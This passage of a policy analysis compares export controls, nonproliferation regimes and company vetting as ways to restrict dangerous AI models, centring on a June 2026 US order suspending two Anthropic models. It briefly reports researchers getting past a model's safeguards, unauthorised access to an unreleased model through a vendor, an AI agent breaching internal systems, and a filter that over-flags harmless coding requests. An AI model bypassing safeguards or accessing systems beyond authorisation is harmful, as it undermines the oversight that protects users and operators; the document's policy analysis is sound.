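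This exemption works against tiered access. A developer who posts a biological AI model for anyone to download and share puts it outside the regulations. If the developer instead vets users and forbids them to pass the model on, as Carter and Butchello recommend for riskier tools, the model does not count as published and the regulations apply. Not every user would need a licence, because an unlisted model would probably fall under EAR99. But the developer would still have to check destinations and barred parties, which open release avoids. Lawmakers who want developers to manage access could remove this disincentive with a simple exception for vetted users.

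### Buyers approved in advance

The validated end-user programme is export law's closest equivalent to vetted access. As a legal summary on Mondaq explains, an organisation that passes a rigorous review by several agencies and accepts continuing obligations may receive certain items without a licence for each shipment. The organisation gains speed and certainty, and officials have to assess it only once.

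BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the Validated End User programme to data centres in certain countries. BIS addressed it to "trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites" and required security measures as well as a suitable location. In January 2025 the government split the data centre authorization into two types. One let a company from a favoured country build data centres in much of the world, while the other covered a single country. Both limited computing power.

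The government abolished the data-centre version in November 2026 but kept the general programme. A data centre could have met every security requirement and still lost this route to chips within about two years because Washington changed its policy. That risk makes government approval a less reliable basis for long-term investment.

### Four international regimes

A buyer refused in one country can try a supplier in another. Supplier governments therefore agree on common lists of controlled items, but each government usually makes its own licensing decisions.

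The **Wassenaar Arrangement**, founded in 1996, has 42 members and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agree on the control lists by consensus, undertake to control the listed items through their own laws, and tell each other about certain sales and refusals. The commitment is political, not a treaty obligation, and no member can veto another's sale. Translating the lists into national law takes a lot of work and can take years, as it did with intrusion software. One US rule that BIS issued after a plenary meeting revised 42 entries, added one and removed one. Consensus lets any member, including Russia, block a new entry, so smaller groups sometimes act on their own. According to a note in BIS regulations, Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024.

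The **Australia Group** began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with materials bought from Western companies. It covers chemicals, pathogens and the equipment for making chemical and biological weapons, including some automated DNA synthesisers. Members agree to require export licences for the items on its lists and to refuse an export if they judge that it is likely to contribute to a weapon. They also share their refusals and consult before approving a sale essentially the same as one another member has refused. This "no undercut" rule reduces what members can gain by being less careful than their competitors. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Its lists govern only exports, so members do not have to license a laboratory's purchase of a fermenter from a domestic supplier.

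The **Nuclear Suppliers Group** formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under its guidelines, which are not legally binding, members export items made specially for nuclear work only if the buying country promises to use them peacefully and, in most cases, accepts international inspection of all its nuclear material. A separate list covers dual-use items. Members also agree to show extra restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The same division between tool and product makes the fuel bank possible. Although this is the strictest supplier group, in 2008 it made a political judgment to trust India and exempted it from the full inspection requirement, mainly because the United States had argued for it.

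The **Chemical Weapons Convention**, a treaty in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons primarily by purpose. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and keeps only a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists, and a waterworks may store tonnes of it, but a shell filled with it is a chemical weapon. The lists mainly determine which chemicals countries must declare and how closely inspectors monitor them. Members must never develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they have, accept inspections, and make the banned activities a crime for everyone on their territory.

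A definition based on purpose covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, including any that an AI model might design. A list covers a new poison only after officials learn of it and agree to add it. But purpose is harder to prove than the presence of a listed substance, and inspectors usually have to infer it from quantities, equipment and records. Quantity is less useful as evidence for software, because one copy of a program can be used in any number of attacks.

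### Goods controlled because of their tools

The US foreign direct product rules extend export controls to some goods made entirely abroad. Without these rules, a foreign factory could buy American machines and sell what it made to anyone, and the controls would lose much of their effect.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced AI chip for a customer elsewhere in Asia. No American company owns the chip, and it never enters the United States. According to BIS, the chip can still fall under US law if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if an essential machine in the factory, including testing equipment, is a direct product of certain American technology. The exporter then follows the usual steps to determine whether the sale needs a licence.

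Each version of the US foreign direct product rule combines a type of product with a country, buyer or use. The advanced computing version applies to chips going anywhere in the world. The Russia and Belarus version covers anything on the control list made with any listed American software or technology. Another version covers a foreign chipmaking machine just because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment.

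The direct product rules reverse the Foresight Institute's scheme by restricting a product because of the tool that made it. Two identical chips can differ in legal status if only one came from a factory with American machines. Applied to biology, the same reasoning would put a foreign company's drug under US control if a listed American model had helped to design it.

The rules give a government power over a tool long after its sale, which ordinary licensing cannot do. That power lasts only while factories have no good alternative to the American tool, and it gives them a reason to look for one. The rules also depend on each company knowing how its suppliers made their parts. BIS offers a voluntary model certificate that a supplier can sign to pass this information on, but the buyer must still investigate signs that the certificate may be wrong.

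### Chip-design software

In late May 2025 BIS restricted a development tool by writing to individual companies. It told the leading makers of chip-design software, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to supply customers in China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test chips with billions of transistors before a factory makes them. In early July, while the US and China were carrying out a trade deal, BIS withdrew the restrictions and the companies resumed sales.

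The software is in some ways ideal to restrict. Few companies make the most advanced versions, and nobody can rebuild it from a finished chip. Chinese engineers already had copies, but customers normally need keys from the supplier to keep a program running. BIS regulations treat a key like the software it unlocks, so if the government imposes a new licence requirement after a sale, later keys need a licence too. A supplier can therefore lose the right to renew a program that it lawfully sold, which gives the government some of the power to cut off existing users that the owner of a hosted model has.

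However, the decision applied to Chinese customers regardless of how they had behaved. A company designing chips for washing machines lost access along with companies that worked for the army, and it regained access without having to prove anything. The restriction lasted less than six weeks, too short to show whether it could have slowed Chinese chip design. But it gave Chinese customers a good reason to pay for domestic alternatives, since their access could end again in the next trade dispute.

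### The control on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control AI models directly in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a control-list entry for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Mondaq, exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence. Companies from a group of favoured countries could have used an exception, and officials would normally have refused applications for most other destinations.

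The entry left out three kinds of weights:

- weights that anyone could download, as long as they met the legal definition of published;
- weights of a private model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model;
- weights of a private model built on a published one, if the extra training stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

The government believed no model yet met the definition. It also wrote a direct product rule for weights, under which a model trained abroad on controlled American chips would have come under US control.

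The exclusions were sensible, because restricting one model achieves little when a comparable one is freely available. But they also let a developer avoid the control by publishing a model's weights, a step that nobody can reverse. The training threshold would probably have missed even dangerous biological AI tools, which usually need far less training than general models.

The rule also sorted countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed the country tiers and the entry for model weights. The government can still restrict a particular model by order, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

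### Renting AI chips from abroad

After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, companies there could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the leading importers of AI chips. Chinese companies could also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries until the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance against it in May 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports one supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through this route in about a year.

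BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

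A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s are enough to pass the threshold. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

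Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company. The chips' combined score is about 12.7 million, so the supplier needs a licence if it knows of the arrangement. Splitting the chips between two sites would not remove this requirement if the sites work as one system. Renting them to a Norwegian start-up that trains a model for the Chinese company would not remove it either, because the rule applies beyond the direct customer, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Renting 750 chips would need no licence under this part of the rule, because their combined score is just under 11.9 million.

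Chip suppliers' duty to know their customers now extends to their customers' customers. A supplier must obtain a data centre's records of the checks it made on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide the records, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The data centre's operator needs a licence if it starts serving a restricted company at this scale after the chips arrive. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

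The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The chips themselves now need a licence, whatever their use, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, except for transactions involving only pre-approved organisations.

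Lawyers doubt that the government has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The government can argue that it is regulating the supply and use of American chips, over which it has clear authority. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips and weaker when an operator abroad takes on a new customer.

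BIS also says that part of the restriction is not new. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words as covering a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it tells companies to report their own past violations. A company that relied on the older advice about cloud computing could reasonably feel that the rule had changed retroactively.

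Like the control on model weights, the threshold does little to restrict biological AI tools. Training RoseTTAFold took eight graphics processors, about a hundredth of the number of H100s that the rule allows. The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported, so under its terms a Chinese company could still rent them.

### The instruments compared

The table compares a company's tiered access programme with US export controls and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first column describes the usual pattern in the AI programmes, which differ in detail.

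| | Company's tiered access | US export controls | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Use of the company's own tool | Listed items, and any item for a barred user, use or country | Any toxic chemical meant for a banned purpose |
| Ground of trust | Identity, qualifications and conduct | Mostly nationality, headquarters and destination, with conduct considered for barred parties | Purpose, judged partly by type and quantity |
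| Who decides | The company | The Commerce Department, often with other agencies | National governments, with international inspectors |
| Products | Mostly open | May need a licence, even if made abroad | Open for permitted purposes, with extra rules for listed chemicals |
| Publications | The company can withhold only its own material | Mostly exempt | No general restriction |
| Domestic users | Usually face the same checks as foreigners | Citizens and permanent residents mostly need no licence | Fully covered |
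| Penalties | Loss of access, possibly a lawsuit | Fines, loss of export rights, up to 20 years in prison | Criminal penalties under national law |
| Appeal | Often only a new application | Within the Commerce Department, with little role for courts | National courts, for people accused of a crime |
| Speed | Days to weeks | Normally up to 90 days, though officials can stop the clock | No wait for most permitted uses |

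Export controls cannot replace vetting, for the reasons given in the rows on domestic users and trust. The man who ordered plague bacteria with a forged letterhead in 1995 was an American using an American supplier, so an export rule would not have applied to him. Tiered access is weak against foreign states, because a company can check an applicant's papers but has few ways to discover that a foreign intelligence service set up the applicant's employer.

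### Choosing and combining them

An export control works best when the main concern is a rival state and the tool is a physical one that few countries make and buyers cannot copy. Chipmaking machines meet all of these conditions, while most open-weight models meet none, since anyone can copy them and the regulations exempt published material. A government acting alone also has to be sure that buyers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, so it mattered that Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chipmaking equipment too.

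Tiered access suits hosted tools whose dangerous users could be anywhere, including the provider's own country. It can distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal in the same city, which export rules based only on the destination country cannot do. When the tool is physical and the danger is domestic, a government can license the user, as the United States does for people who work with dangerous pathogens.

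A ban on certain purposes is useful for almost any dual-use technology because it restricts no legitimate work. But it mostly takes effect after someone has prepared or committed a crime, so it cannot replace restrictions on tools when one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. It can also give the other instruments legal support, because a company can remove a customer who tries to build a weapon but needs a state to prosecute them.

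Governments and companies already combine these methods. The licence conditions for selling chips to China require the buyer to check its customers, and the remote-access rule requires chip suppliers to examine data centres' checks. A similar arrangement could cover AI models with strong hacking or biology capabilities. A government would bar certain states and organisations from access, the company would vet everyone else, and misuse would be a crime whatever the user's nationality.

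The main difficulty is deciding whether the company's or the government's answer counts when they disagree. A French virologist might pass every check that a company makes and still need a licence because of her nationality. One solution, modelled on the validated end-user programme, is for governments to approve her institute once and for the company then to treat her like any other applicant. The approval would be worth little to the institute if officials could withdraw it without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. A workable scheme would therefore give approved organisations notice and a hearing before withdrawing approval, except in an emergency, and let them finish work that poses no immediate danger.

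## The June 2026 export order on two AI models, and who should choose the users

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to overrule Anthropic's decision about who could use two of its models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release of Fable 5 several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

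At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick's department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

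Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An IP address gives a rough location, but it does not show whether someone in Ohio is a Canadian citizen. Even a foreign passport would not always have shown that a user was barred, because export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

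On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

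Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block what Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so ordinary programmers bore some of the burden of the settlement.

### A voluntary review and a limited release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order with a gentler procedure. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence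 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

Participation is voluntary. Trump's order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance for releasing AI models. This wording does not stop officials from using another law to the same effect, as Lutnick soon did.

Officials were still designing the procedure when OpenAI was ready to release its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI showed them the model in advance and, at their request, opened it on 26 June to only about 20 customers. Accounts differ on who chose these customers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had told the government about their participation. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles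 Times) says the administration had approved them. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed to a broad release.

OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, but the two may differ less than they appear to. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the president's procedure, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer can still decline the review, but it has good reason to expect a letter from BIS if it does.

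### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A provision of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence by letter when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds depend on the idea that a company exports something when it lets a foreigner use a model on its server.

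If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights and source code stay on a server, and only text reaches Canada. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might claim to control in such an exchange: the weights, the answers and the access.

Export law fits the model weights best, since the weights are the technology itself. But a rule about weights would mainly restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards, and would not affect the engineer in Toronto.

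The government has a stronger case for controlling the models' answers. Some hacking advice might count as technology under the export rules, if someone needs it to make or use a controlled item. The user receives the answer, so the company has clearly released it. But Lutnick's letter named the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking. Harvard Law Review also argues that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access, which BIS said in 2016 is not a release.

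That leaves access, which the letter restricted. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud services are not exports, and that advice was still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. The risk of distillation would be a better reason to limit the volume of answers than to ban asking even one question.

The military-intelligence provision has a different weakness. Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported skills gave this fear a factual basis, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in every country on these grounds. The government's best defence is that intelligence services disguise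 themselves, and Anthropic had already reported tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese laboratories. But a foreign service can also open an account in an American's name, and the letter did not cover such accounts.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. The letters may not need a review, but that does not explain how Lutnick could also rely on the act's section on emerging technologies.

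Rozenshtein thought the order had a legal basis that was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who wrote after the letter came out were more doubtful.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government over the order on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some controls. Legion dropped the case after regaining access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. The order lasted 18 days, and orders that short usually end before a court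 can rule on them.

### The dormant control on model weights

Commerce could in principle have used the control list instead of a private letter. Harvard Law Review considers this unlikely because, by its account, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026.

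The later date is right. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a month before the order, that the unenforced rule was still legally in effect. But the rule would have been of little use to Lutnick, because it covered weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive, and he would have had to revive a policy that his own department had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

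### Whether the order was justified

The government's best argument is that it could restore access later but could not take back whatever a foreign intelligence service had learned or stolen while access remained open. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics dismiss this too easily, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late to matter. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable's filters failed badly, the public would have access to that model.

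David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that before the order, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Kessler denied that Lutnick had acted on the basis of a phone call, and said the government makes its own assessments of the risks of frontier models. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own national-security systems. AI companies make much the same argument for giving defenders early access.

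But getting this head start meant cutting off the defenders too. Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical software when they lost it along with everyone else. Some of this may have been avoidable, since Anthropic knew who these partners were. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even if the partners had kept access, though, each would have had to keep its foreign staff away from the model until Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

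On 14 June a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter had 54 signatories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. SC Media reported that they called such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and pointed to similar abilities in other models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download. If they were right, the order did very little to hinder attackers while depriving law-abiding users of a useful tool.

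Anthropic later found that every weaker model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report that had prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but outsiders could check it because the other models were public. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

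This evidence makes it hard to defend the order as a response to Amazon's report alone. It is weaker evidence about the larger danger, because it does not show how well Fable's filters would hold up against a more capable attacker. Officials may also have had information they did not publish. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company.

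Hoefer traces the dispute to two theories of control. Under the narrower theory, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under the broader one, a dangerous capability is enough, whatever else is available. The experts argued from the narrower theory and the administration seems to have acted on the broader one, but no published standard committed it to either. Hoefer expects officials to drift towards the broader theory because it is easier to administer. Testing one model for a capability is much easier than surveying what every other model can do.

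Both companies accepted some government role. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that no developer can make a model immune to every trick, so if one narrow weakness justified a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. OpenAI accepted its own restriction as a short-term step, but warned that such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. Both companies sell access and lose money when a release is late, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

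Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. It would measure how much a weakness lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Officials and companies could then at least argue about a weakness using the same measures. But a weakness would score low on the first measure whenever other models could do as much, so a government that adopted the scale would be accepting much of the companies' side of Hoefer's dispute.

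### Company, government or independent body

Within a few months, developers and officials tried or proposed several ways of choosing trusted users.

| Model | Users | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from 9 June 2026 | A small group of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | American organisations listed in an annex to Lutnick's letter | The Commerce Department, after talks with Anthropic |
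| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June to 9 July | About 20 customers | OpenAI, with the administration's approval by the Associated Press's account |
| Covered models under the executive order | Trusted partners with early access | The developer and the government together, if the developer volunteers |

The developer usually knows most about what its model can do and can watch how people use it, but it knows much less about who its applicants really are. An intelligence agency may recognise a front company whose paperwork looks perfect, which is the best reason to give the government some part in choosing users. The government, however, is several agencies with different views. Under the executive order, the NSA decides which models are covered, while Commerce sent the June letters. When BIS published its rule on remote access to AI chips in November, it noted that the Treasury and the National Security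 Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

The usual objection to letting companies choose the users is that they have commercial interests. Reddie points out that society now expects companies to compete, innovate and protect national security at once. A developer might admit a large customer on weak evidence, or keep a security firm waiting because that firm sells a competing product. Government selection does not entirely remove this problem. The June order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Officials need to check such reports independently, even when the company means well.

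The strongest objection to letting the government choose the users is that it might choose them by political favour. Anthropic had raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that these actions were unlawful and had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

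That was a separate case and does not prove that the export order was retaliation. OpenAI also had to limit its release, though its relations with the administration were less contentious. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable capabilities. A university or charity that had criticised the administration might reasonably doubt that officials would judge its application on security grounds alone.

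Neither arrangement offers a good way to appeal. A defender whom Anthropic rejects can reapply to Anthropic. An organisation missing from Lutnick's annex had no published criteria to meet and no obvious official to ask. The four House members wanted to know what standard Commerce would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide.

Foreign users fare worst when one government chooses who gets access. The June exemption went to American organisations, although Glasswing also had partners abroad. When the licence requirement ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its international partners could have Mythos 5 back. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British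 users lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. A company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to treat them better, but it can do so only while the law allows it.

An independent body could avoid some of these conflicts. IBBIS, the biosecurity organisation that decides who may see the restricted files from the DNA-screening studies, already does this job on a small scale. A body for AI models would have to handle far more applicants and hire people who understand hacking. If the developers funded it, it might grow lenient, and if one government funded it, foreign users would have little reason to trust it more than they trust that government. It would see secret intelligence only if an agency shared it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for third-party assessment and for protection against political favouritism, but his proposal concerns whether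 the government may block a model, not who should choose its users.

Dividing the work makes more sense than giving it all to one of them. Companies can handle routine applications, because they already have the staff and the usage records. A government can list barred parties and object to particular applicants. An independent body can write the admission criteria and hear appeals, with some reviewers cleared to see secret evidence. In an emergency, officials could suspend access, but the suspension would lapse after a week unless they convinced those reviewers. In June, this rule would have forced Commerce to produce its evidence by the 19th, a week before it exempted anyone. A reviewer might wrongly restore access to a dangerous model, so the deadline would have to be longer for a tool that could help cause a pandemic than for one that finds software flaws.

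### What could settle the question

No American law creates such a system. The closest bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. That would answer much of the objection that access is not an export, but Commerce would still have to show that a given model is a controlled item. The bill would not determine who picks the trusted users or who hears their complaints. It had not become law by mid-November, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

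Commerce could act without waiting for Congress by having BIS publish the technical features that worry it in a holding category on the control list, as Mayer Brown suggests. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model was affected, although a published threshold would not resolve the doubt about remote access. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

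The November rule on AI chips left the matter open. It did not replace the old entry for model weights, but it gave BIS another power to impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. Lutnick did not give up his legal theory when he ended the June controls. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his 30 June letter, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports.

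## How long restrictions hold and when to lift them

A restriction on a tool can stop working before anyone decides to lift it. Someone may gain unauthorized access to the tool, copy it, or build an equivalent. The owner of a hosted tool can cut off an intruder's access, but cannot recall stolen model weights or control an equivalent tool that a rival built independently.

### Unauthorised access

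A handful of people in a private Discord group reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, which cites Bloomberg. The group was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*.

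David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. He gave no evidence for that, but planning for it is sensible, since an intelligence service can recruit a contractor too.

A leak becomes likely as a programme grows. Suppose 1,000 organisations have access to a tool, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of having an account stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 avoid theft in a given year is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 99%. The other rows of the table cover different numbers of organisations or levels of security.

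| Organisations admitted | Yearly chance of a theft at each | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average number of organisations hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% | 0.5 |

Project Glasswing had about 50 members in April and about 200 after June. If every organisation in the largest programme became ten times harder to steal from, the chance of a theft would still be 39%. Real thefts are correlated, because a flaw in a shared log-in service could expose dozens of members at once. That would make years without theft more common, but years with thefts much worse.

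An owner who expects thefts can still limit how long the stolen access lasts. Five thieves who each keep access for three days get 15 days of use in total, compared with about 450 if nobody notices them for three months. Anthropic's rule that Defense Access members replace their keys at least every seven days would cap the total at 35 days if the thieves were using stolen keys and could not get the new ones.

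Stolen weights are much worse, because closing an account does not affect a copy on someone else's computer. In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that they had not reached model weights or customers' conversations, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the route the same day.

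### Independent rebuilding

Rivals can copy part of a model's skill through distillation or catch up through their own research. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it expected skills like those of Mythos to spread before long. In June it predicted that more developers could have similar models within six to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027 (SecurityBrief). OpenAI had already introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity research in May, only a month after Mythos Preview (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

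A restriction on a closed model would serve little purpose if anyone could download a comparable model, but a second closed model does little to weaken the restriction if its owner also vets users.

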